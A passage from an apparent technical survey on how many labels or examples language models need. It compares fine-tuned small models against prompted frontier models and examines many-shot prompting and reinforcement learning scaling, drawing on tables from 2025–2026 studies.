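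The first two results are almost the same when divided by the number of classes: 33 to 83 labels per class on HateXplain and 39 to 78 on HWU64. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, and about 100 labels per class were still not enough on CLINC150. Jev without any labels scored within 0.3 points of DeBERTa trained on the full CLINC150 training set, so DeBERTa had almost no room to overtake it.

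These figures also leave out some labels. Iqbal and colleagues chose the learning rate and the best point in training using a separate development set, which had 1,921 labelled posts for HateXplain. Perez and colleagues proposed counting such labels too, which would put the break-even point for HateXplain above 2,000. On HWU64, at least, the range stayed the same when Iqbal and colleagues made those choices using only labels within the budget.

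### What the label's name leaves out

The intent of a request to set an alarm is clear from its wording, but whether a post counts as offensive or hateful depends on where the annotators drew the line. On HateXplain, no model scored above 0.514 without training on the dataset, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.645 after training on all of it.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, looked for this problem across 24 published papers. They replaced each paper's own predictor with Jev, gave it the paper's label definitions and no examples, and scored it on 46 test sets. Jev came within half a point of the original method, or beat it, on 12 of them. Where the original method had trained on the paper's labels, it did so on only 4 of 38. (They picked 15 of the papers as likely hard cases, so these shares would not hold for classification in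 general.)

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls to annotation conventions that the label's name does not convey. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. But stating such conventions in Jev's instructions raised its score by only 2.5 points. A full search for better questions, using 500 labels, added 14.4 points, so labels probably provide more than the unstated conventions.

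Missing instructions also affect one of the best-known earlier results. *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared five fine-tuned small models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four political tasks.

| Task | Best fine-tuned model (accuracy) | Best of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news | 0.92 | 0.87 |
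| Stance on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Anger in German political texts | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Parties' positions on the EU | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Only the first row looks like a fair test. In the printed prompt for the second task, the answer options are a positive or negative "attitudinal stance towards", with no mention of Kavanaugh. In the EU task, 83% of the texts fell in the human coders' middle category, which covered criticism of EU policy and demands for reform. The prompt labelled this category "Pro-Leave demands", although people can want to reform the EU without wanting to leave it.

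When asked whether a text expressed anger, a yes-or-no question, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus were right 15% of the time, far below guessing. Reversing all their answers would have raised that to 85%, close to the fine-tuned models. This looks more like a mix-up of the two labels somewhere in the pipeline than an inability to recognise anger, though Bucher and Martini attribute it to the specialised nature of the task.

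In their learning curves, RoBERTa-large improved quickly up to 200 to 500 labels and then levelled off. With more than 200 labels, it did better on all four tasks than BART, an older model of similar size used without task-specific training.

### Half a billion parameters against GPT-5.4

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) used more careful prompts in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, which tested relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them, such as employer or birthplace. They fine-tuned five open models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 pooled examples. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the list of allowed relations but no examples. The table gives F1, excluding the "no relation" class, for the best model with under a billion parameters.

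| Dataset | Relation types | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDS | 4 | 0.883 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| SemEval-2010 | 9 | 0.856 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 0.792 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| TACRED | 41 | 0.647 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 0.724 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| REBEL | 268 | 0.901 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| Average | | 0.828 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

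The best fine-tuned models also beat the frontier models on two literary datasets, so the frontier models led on none of the nine. They had appeared to lead on GIDS in an earlier evaluation on a sample, but they did not lead on the full test set. The small model's margin tends to be larger on datasets with more relation types, which fits what Pecher and colleagues found.

Some of the fine-tuned model's lead in the table comes from the set-up. Its prompt included two worked examples, while the frontier models were given none. When Christou and Tsoumakas trained and tested the same small model without examples, it averaged 0.714, only two points ahead of GPT-5.4, though Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, still reached 0.821. GPT-5.4 also ran at its default setting, with no reasoning before it answered, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

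One of the literary datasets is a particularly poor guide to ability because GPT-4o wrote its labels and added 90 relations that were not on the official list of 48. Without the added relations, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.32 to 0.44, compared with 0.76 for the best-scoring small model on the literary tasks.

Christou and Tsoumakas did not vary the amount of data, so their results only show that the break-even point is below the amount they used. It could be quite low for CoNLL04, because only about 620 of the 200,000 examples came from that dataset if the pool kept its proportions, although the rest were for closely related tasks. With this many labels, model size hardly mattered. RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters and was trained separately on each dataset, averaged 0.826, while the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 0.824.

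### Have break-even points risen?

A better general model raises the number of labels that an unchanged small model needs to match it. On the median learning curve that Je and Raffel measured, a 6.5-point improvement in the general model would raise that number from 1,000 to 5,000, and with a slightly larger improvement the small model could not match it.

Whether a small model beats a frontier model can depend on which company's frontier model it is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806 without examples and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846.

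Small models have improved too. When Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B instead of DeBERTa, it overtook Jev with at most 100 labels on two of the five datasets and with at most 2,500 on all five, though only barely on CLINC150. Qwen3.5-4B is newer and several times larger than DeBERTa, and it also reads a description of each label, so the comparison does not show which of these differences accounts for the improvement.

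None of these studies answers the question directly, because none keeps the dataset and the small model fixed while replacing the general model with newer ones. Break-even points have probably risen where labels are self-explanatory, as on CLINC150, but they are still low on some tasks with idiosyncratic labels. Šuppa and Kopčan chose eight cases for their large gaps, and in seven of them a small model fine-tuned on 500 labels, plus a validation set, beat untrained Jev.

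Even with long instructions, a frontier model may not match a fine-tuned small model. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 needed a 3,810-token prompt explaining 34 grammar concepts with examples and edge cases, but fine-tuned small models still outperformed the prompted frontier models.

### The two sides get different amounts of data

In these comparisons, the small model has seen hundreds or thousands of labels and the general model has seen few or none. A win for the small model therefore shows that labels can replace prior ability on that task, but it does not mean that the small model learns better. Christou and Tsoumakas likewise attribute their result to training on the task, not to any intrinsic strength of small models.

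*OraclePhys* (2026) reports a structural-engineering task on which Claude Opus 4.8, given 32 worked examples in the prompt, did not match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 labelled structures. Claude did no better than a simple formula and scored 0.30 below the small model on a scale from 0 to 1, though the small model had 125 times as many examples.

Šuppa and Kopčan made the comparison more equal by giving Jev and the small models the same 500 training labels and validation set, on 13 tasks where untrained Jev had fallen short. They could not change Jev's weights, so they used the labels to find better questions and to fit a small statistical model to its answers. This closed a median of 72% of the gap to the original papers' methods, most of which used far more labels. Fine-tuned small models closed 59%. When one task where their training was unstable is excluded, the two approaches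 were within two points of each other on average. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger and newer open model, on the same 500 labels closed 97%. It did significantly better than the small models on nine of the 13 tasks and worse on none.

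## Does a stronger model gain more from examples in its prompt?

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has to pick up the pattern while it processes the prompt. Each new prompt has to include the examples again.

A learning curve for prompting also has a maximum length, because all the examples, the question and the answer have to fit in the *context window*, the largest amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, so its curves stop at 100 examples or fewer. Some fine-tuning curves extend to millions of examples.

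### GPT-3 and its smaller siblings

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compares eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. The gap between large and small models was therefore wider with examples in the prompt than without. By contrast, in most fine-tuning comparisons the gap shrinks as training examples are added.

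The clearest case is a word puzzle in which the model removes stray punctuation and spaces from between a word's letters. The largest model solved 8% of these with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100, while smaller models improved less as examples were added. Examples helped the largest model much less on trivia questions, where the answer has to come from pretraining. It scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen.

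On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. The large version of BERT averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to exceed that score. But even the largest GPT-3 model did badly on some tasks. It scored 49.4% on WiC with 32 examples, where guessing gives 50%, and with 100 examples it correctly reversed the letters of a word less than 1% of the time.

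The smaller models scored at chance more often. On ANLI, a hard three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model below 175 billion parameters scored about 33%, which is chance, even with examples. In arithmetic, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right about half the time and most other problems less than 10% of the time. The largest model did better at arithmetic without examples than any smaller model did with them, so part of that gap existed without examples.

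### Why a weak model's curve can stay flat

To benefit from examples in its prompt, a model has to work out the rule behind them and then apply it. If it can't do both with its current weights, more examples won't improve its answers. Fine-tuning can overcome this limit because it changes the weights.

*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested the two steps separately with invented arithmetic. It applied one of nine altered rules to simple calculations, for instance that "+" means multiplication or that every result changes sign. Some prompts stated the rule, while others showed only worked examples.

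Knowing ordinary arithmetic helps little on this test, so it is useful for comparing models. With no examples, nearly all of them score just under 20%, which is the share of questions where the ordinary answer is also right under the new rule. The table gives accuracy (%) when the prompt contained only examples.

| Model | 0 examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
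| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.7 | 33.0 | 45.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |

The gap between GPT-5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model grows from about two points at the start to 54 after eight examples and 71 after 512. Among the Qwen models, which belong to one generation, accuracy rises with size up to 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion model does slightly worse. The newer OpenAI models are far ahead of GPT-4o-mini, but they also reason at length before answering, so we can't tell from the table how much of their lead comes from this reasoning and how much from better pretraining.

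The weaker models' main difficulty was finding the rule. Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule without examples, but 51.3% when it gave 512 examples without the rule. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% and 47.3% respectively. Only GPT-5 did better with 512 examples (87.7%) than with the rule alone (83.7%).

A control experiment shows how much the task affects the way the gap between stronger and weaker models changes with more examples. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the arithmetic signs with meaningless letters, so that a model had to learn, say, that "5 A 4" means 5 + 4. The table below compares the results with those from the version in which familiar signs swap meanings. I calculated the scores for the swapped signs from the differences O'Brien and colleagues report.

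| Task | Model | 0 examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar signs swapped | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 44.5 |
| Letters as signs | Qwen2.5 7B | 28.4 | 57.8 | 72.4 | 77.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 23.1 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

With swapped signs, the 7-billion model learns nothing from 512 examples, and the gap grows all the way to 25 points. With letters, the gap jumps to 39 points at eight examples and then falls to 22, because the larger model has almost nothing left to gain. So the GPT-3 pattern and the usual fine-tuning pattern need not conflict. Two models that start level have to separate before one can catch up, and a short prompt may show only the separation. (A fine-tuned classifier starts near chance whatever the model's size, but published curves usually begin after that point.)

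A curve can also be flat because it stops before the model has seen enough examples. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to translate constructed languages. For those with vocabularies invented from scratch, such as Klingon, scores stayed low for the first 16,000 tokens of training data, eight times what GPT-3's 2,048-token window could hold, and then rose steeply. Fine-tuning and prompting may not start to raise scores at the same point, but a curve that stops at 2,048 tokens can't rule out a later rise.

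Some flat curves have little to do with learning. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, never scored above 8% on the invented arithmetic at any of the tabulated example counts. With no examples, 61.5% of its answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

### From dozens of examples to thousands

Later models have much larger context windows, with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 able to process up to 128,000 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). This made room for *many-shot* in-context learning, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt. Agarwal and colleagues began studying this systematically in 2024 and found that hundreds of examples improved performance substantially, as *AdapShot* (2026) recounts. Bertsch and colleagues later found that gains continued longest, as more examples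 were added, on tasks with many possible labels.

But the largest prompt is not always the best. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that Agarwal and colleagues had already seen scores peak before the prompt reached the maximum number of examples.

If stronger models simply learned for longer, their curves should level off later. Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MIR-Bench*, offer a test of this with 15 models and prompts of 4 to 2,048 examples. Each example was an input and output of a hidden computer program, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The best model was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, with an accuracy just under 0.7. Most of the others, GPT-4o among them, stayed below 0.4. Yet o1-mini stopped improving at about the same point as most weaker models, at 256 examples or fewer. Its curve was higher but no longer. (Beyond 512 examples,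 many models declined partly because the prompt no longer fitted in the window.)

In the invented arithmetic, GPT-5 began to level off at around 32 examples. Between 64 and 512 examples, it gained 3.9 points and Qwen2.5 7B gained 4.0. Because GPT-5 had far fewer errors left to correct, these similar gains removed about 24% of its remaining errors and 6% of Qwen2.5 7B's.

The start of a strong model's curve can also be misleading, because several rules may fit the same few examples. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether answers marked wrong followed from another rule that fitted everything in the prompt. Counting such answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by 59 points with one example, but made almost no difference with 16 or more. Much of GPT-5's apparent improvement over the first few examples therefore came from the prompt becoming less ambiguous.

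Smaller models often get worse with long prompts. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), four models with up to about 8 billion parameters improved, peaked and then declined as examples were added. The performance of Qwen2.5 versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters, built for context windows of a million tokens, dropped sharply after about 900 examples. The effect of prompt length also depends on how a model has to use the examples. *AdapShot* cites work by Zou and colleagues in which models could handle 64,000 tokens when they only had to find similar examples, but some got worse by 16,000 tokens when they had to learn from all the examples together.

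### Reasoning matters more than size

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts containing up to 128 worked solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. Models without special training in reasoning, even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gave unstable results and often got worse as solutions were added. Models trained to reason before answering kept improving, including Qwen3 with only 8 billion parameters. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while the reasoning it wrote for each problem became 24% shorter.

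Qwen3 is newer than Llama 3.3, so the comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of being a newer model. Chung and colleagues tried to separate the two by switching off Qwen3-14B's reasoning. With the same 128 solutions in the prompt, its geometry score fell to 65.8%. This shows that reasoning helps, but it might help just as much with 16 solutions. Showing that reasoning makes *additional examples* more useful would also require scores with reasoning off for smaller numbers of solutions, and they report only the score for 128.

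They also found that the order of the solutions mattered more as more were added, the reverse of what earlier studies had found for classification. A single run with 128 worked solutions is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from such a large prompt.

A small model can also learn to use long prompts better than a much stronger one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 7B on about three million synthetic prediction problems, each with a table of labelled rows followed by rows to classify. On real tables from finance, biology and other fields, the model's accuracy rose steadily from 8 examples to 1,024. With many examples, it beat GPT-5-mini and other strong models by about 15% on average. The prompts left out the column names, so GPT-5-mini could not use its main advantage, general knowledge about the subject.

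O'Brien and colleagues had much less success when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to infer rules from examples. The model did well on its training problems but mostly failed to transfer the skill to a rule left out of training. I suspect much of the difference is due to variety, since they had only nine kinds of rule and Dong had millions of different problems. Either way, a model's general strength is partly separate from its ability to use a long prompt.

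### Languages and rules from outside the training data

The gap should be widest on material that no model saw in pretraining, because models can then learn it only from the prompt. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* using artificial languages, which are sets of symbol strings generated by a grammar. They gave 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) example strings, then measured how reliably each model assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with one error. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

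With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the Qwen2.5 models averaged 0.78, the Llama 2 models 0.77 and the newer Llama 3 models only 0.59. Larger models were not reliably better either, since Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one. The results also changed when Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the symbols, and they were worst with symbols that had barely occurred in pretraining. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect familiarity with particular symbols rather than a general ability to learn from prompts.

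*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests frontier models on harder versions of the same problem. Experts wrote 500 bodies of new or obscure material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten frontier models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

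All the models in that test presumably start near zero, so their scores differ because some use the prompt better than others. Learning may not explain all of the difference, because Dou and colleagues trace some of the failures to poor instruction-following and trouble with long texts. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks that required finding a pattern in experimental data or working within a simulation. That fits the results on invented arithmetic, where inferring a rule was harder than applying one. The scores date from February 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

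A few examples can be almost useless even to a frontier model. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), five frontier models wrote programs in five esoteric programming languages, for which very little public code exists. Adding examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, although the models scored 89 points lower in these languages than in mainstream ones. Two or three sample programs may be too few to show how such an unusual language works.

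Vocabulary lists help more. Jeong and colleagues gave models dictionary entries for the words in each sentence they had to translate into English. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct translation, by 9.8 points for languages with invented vocabularies and by 5.1 for languages built from existing words, such as Interlingua. The gains for OLMo-2-13B, an older open model, were 8.2 and 6.2. The newer model gained more than the older one only on invented vocabularies, where it had less prior knowledge to draw on, and two models are too few to support a general conclusion. Jeong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, but report its translation scores without these dictionary entries.

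These three benchmarks show that 2026 models can still struggle to learn from a prompt. None of them measures how a frontier model's score changes from no examples to hundreds, as *MatheMagic* does for GPT-5, so they can't tell us whether the newest models need fewer examples than their predecessors.

### The same training set in the prompt or in the weights

All the comparisons so far vary the model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and varied how it received the data. They either put a whole training set in its prompt or fine-tuned it on that set. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated many facts and the model did worse with longer prompts.

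One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For example, a training sentence names Daphne Barrington and then says which film she directed, while the test gives the film and asks for her name. Fine-tuned Gemini scored close to zero when choosing among four names, well below chance, because it always chose names that had been the target in training. With the same sentences in the prompt, it was almost always right.

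The difference was smaller in other tests:

- **Reversed comparisons.** The model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting did better than fine-tuning, but by less than for the celebrities.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and prompting did much better than fine-tuning.
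- **A body of connected facts.** Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Prompting had a moderate advantage on reversals and syllogisms. It had almost none when training gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

The nonsense words probably held prompting back. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the score for prompting dropped considerably.

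They also tested generalisation to new combinations of functions, using an invented procedure that rewrites mathematical expressions somewhat as differentiation does. Training covered some combinations, such as exponentials multiplied by polynomials, and the test used others. With few examples, prompting did better than fine-tuning. Adding examples hardly changed the prompting score, while fine-tuning improved steadily. How well this model generalises from few examples on this task therefore depends on whether it is prompted or fine-tuned.

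To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues first had a language model work out consequences of the training data. They prompted it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from combining a particular document with the rest. They then added its answers to the fine-tuning data. With this *augmentation*, fine-tuning roughly matched prompting on the celebrities and did better than prompting on many of the connected facts. The model learned more from the same human-written examples without any change to its pretraining, though the method required extra computation.

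Only one of their experiments varied the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did *worse* than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. If that holds more widely, a comparison based on prompts will make a large model's lead over a small one look bigger than a comparison based on fine-tuning would. Two models from one family are thin evidence, but the results of Ghosh and colleagues point the same way. With enough fine-tuning examples, such as 512, all 18 of their models scored above 0.99 on the artificial language that had separated them so clearly in prompts. (The prompts held at most 32 examples, which accounts for some of the difference.)

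Ghosh and colleagues disagree with Lampinen about whether fine-tuning or prompting generalises better. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning usually did better. On related languages with slightly different grammars, the two methods tied, and both worked only for the closest relative. Mosbach and colleagues had also found no general advantage for prompting on unfamiliar cases. But the tasks are quite different. In Lampinen's tests, the model mostly has to work out what follows from stated facts, which it can do when the facts are in its prompt. Recognising a grammar takes practice with many strings, and fine-tuning provides more of that practice.

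The number of examples at which fine-tuning becomes the better choice varies widely. On the fictional celebrities, 3,600 examples were not enough for fine-tuning to beat prompting without augmentation. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that methods based on fine-tuning often beat prompting alone with as few as 10 to 100 examples. It also found that fine-tuning a model on prompts that already contained examples consistently did at least as well as the better of the two methods alone.

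## Do stronger models need fewer problems in reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning and prompting show a model the right answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks them. For a mathematics problem, one round of training has three steps:

1. The model attempts the problem several times, often 8 or 16, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
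2. The program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.

The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

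In reinforcement learning, "data" means problems with known answers, and the model may attempt each one thousands of times. Counting problems is useful to the people who have to write them, but it understates how much experience the model has had. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models with 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. For the same number of problems, 32 attempts gave the lowest error but also used the most computation per problem.

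### The head start from a higher success rate

If all 8 attempts at a problem fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the average, so GRPO gives each attempt zero weight and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose a weaker model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and a stronger model has a 20% chance. With 8 attempts per problem, the weaker model will solve about 8% of problems at least once (1 − 0.99⁸), and the stronger about 83% (1 − 0.8⁸). To solve 1,000 problems at least once, the weaker model must try about 13,000 and the stronger about 1,200. The stronger model therefore looks 11 times as sample-efficient at the start of training, even if both learn the same amount from each problem they solve.

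With 32 attempts per problem, the shares rise to about 28% and almost 100%, and the ratio drops below 4. On easy problems the advantage can reverse. With 8 attempts per problem, a model with a 99% success rate gets both successes and failures on only 8% of problems, the same share as a model with a 1% success rate. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes how training stalls for this reason.

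Experiments confirm that a starting success rate of zero seriously hinders training. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods never earned a reward on a task that the base model could not solve, even though two of them ran about five times longer than the others. When the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four solved the task. Ordinary training sets also contain such problems. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems.

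A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it, though. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains a model without an answer key and follows 3,795 problems on which the first 8 attempts all failed. The model eventually solved about 65% of them. Some of these successes may be luck over many more attempts, but training on other problems can also make a hard one solvable.

### Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

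Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of model size. They trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and tested them on 500 others. They ran each set-up three times. (An earlier version of the study stopped at 14 billion parameters.) Their "test loss" L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and they fitted the law

log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

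Here D is the number of training problems, N is the model's size and E(N) sets the height of its curve. The coefficient k(N) measures data efficiency, or how fast errors fall as problems are added. It approaches a limit, K_max, as models grow, and reaches half that limit at size N₀. For base models, which have had only pretraining, the fit to sizes up to 32 billion gave a K_max of 0.163 and an N₀ of 17 billion.

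In the usual scaling law for supervised fine-tuning, the exponent for data is the same for every model size. Here the exponent rises with model size, so the larger model's lead grows as problems are added. By these figures, doubling the number of problems cuts the 7-billion-parameter model's errors by about 3% and the 32-billion-parameter model's by about 7%.

The fit closely predicted the learning curve of the 72-billion-parameter model, which Tan and colleagues had left out when fitting the formula. This model's k is higher than the 32-billion model's, but k rises more slowly as models get larger. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds about 0.026 to k, and going from 32 to 72 billion adds only about the same. The exact limit on k, K_max, is uncertain because the formula assumes that a limit exists and only one model was larger than 32 billion. Fitting the early part of each model's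 own curve gave a K_max of 0.135 instead.

An alternative law in the same study casts doubt on what k measures. It describes each learning curve as an S-shape, using the total improvement that training can bring and the number of problems needed to reach half of that improvement. The table compares the two laws for the base models.

| Model size (billions) | k(N) | Total improvement (points) | Problems needed for half of it |
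|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.024 | 7 | 5,110 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 19 | 3,726 |
| 14 | 0.074 | 25 | 4,555 |
| 32 | 0.106 | 33 | 3,576 |
| 72 | 0.132 | 31 | 5,862 |

Under the alternative law, larger models mostly improve more, but they don't reach the halfway point with fewer problems, and the 72-billion-parameter model needs the most. Tan and colleagues present this law as provisional, and these values come from only the first 30% of training, so the halfway points are rough. Still, both laws fit the curves well, and they lead to different conclusions about whether stronger models need fewer problems.

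Neither law separates what a model learns from the advantage it starts with. Tan and colleagues gave every model the same problems in the same order, which they had set using the success rate of one 7-billion-parameter model. A fairer test would choose problems for each model so that all models start with the same success rate.

With total training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. A data multiplier that counts distinct problems could therefore change by a factor of 25 even if the model stayed the same.

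The same law fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but the limit was lower. According to the fitted values, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gains slightly less from extra problems than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Size alone therefore does not determine how efficiently a model learns from problems.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of model size and pretraining data separately. They pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. The larger model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more. The smaller model improved substantially more when its pretraining included another 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text. The study compared only two sizes, both small, so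 it doesn't refute the Qwen2.5 results, but it suggests that pretraining data can matter more than model size.

### A few hundred problems

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 problems with a fixed number of training steps. Some sets contained only easy problems, and others mixed easy, medium and hard ones in equal parts.

Training on 100 mixed problems raised accuracy on counting problems from 31.3% to 44.2%, the same as training on 500 easy ones. The claim that mixed sets can be up to five times as sample-efficient is based on this result. Larger sets did not always help, because each problem then got fewer passes. With 500 mixed problems, accuracy was only 35.5%. On problems about graphs (networks of points and links), mixed sets did slightly worse than easy ones because the model often reached the length limit before answering.

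Bauer and colleagues ran each set-up only once, and they report two different accuracies for the run with 100 mixed counting problems, 44.2% and 50.0%. They used only one model, so the results can't show whether a stronger model would need fewer problems. The results do suggest that the number needed depends heavily on which problems are in the set.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra mathematical pretraining, on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

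One of the problems that worked well asks for the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The base model could already do every step except, reliably, the last one, a cube root. It gave the listed answer, 12.8, in about 6% of attempts. (The exact answer is closer to 12.7, which it gave more than half the time.)

Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the single problem, so 2,000 steps meant about two million attempts. Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising long afterwards.

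The count of one also leaves out other labelled problems that Wang and colleagues used. They first trained on all 1,209 problems to rank the candidates, and they chose the best checkpoint using the test benchmarks. Under Perez and colleagues' counting rule, all of these problems would count as data. However, the ranking was not essential, because most of the single problems that Wang and colleagues tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

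The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the wind problem alone or on the full set.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
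| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

The larger Qwen2.5-Math model did not get more of its gain from one problem than the smaller one did. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model, with the same 1.5 billion parameters but without the extra mathematical pretraining, got much less. (Llama's full gain was only 2.3 points, too small for its share to mean much.)

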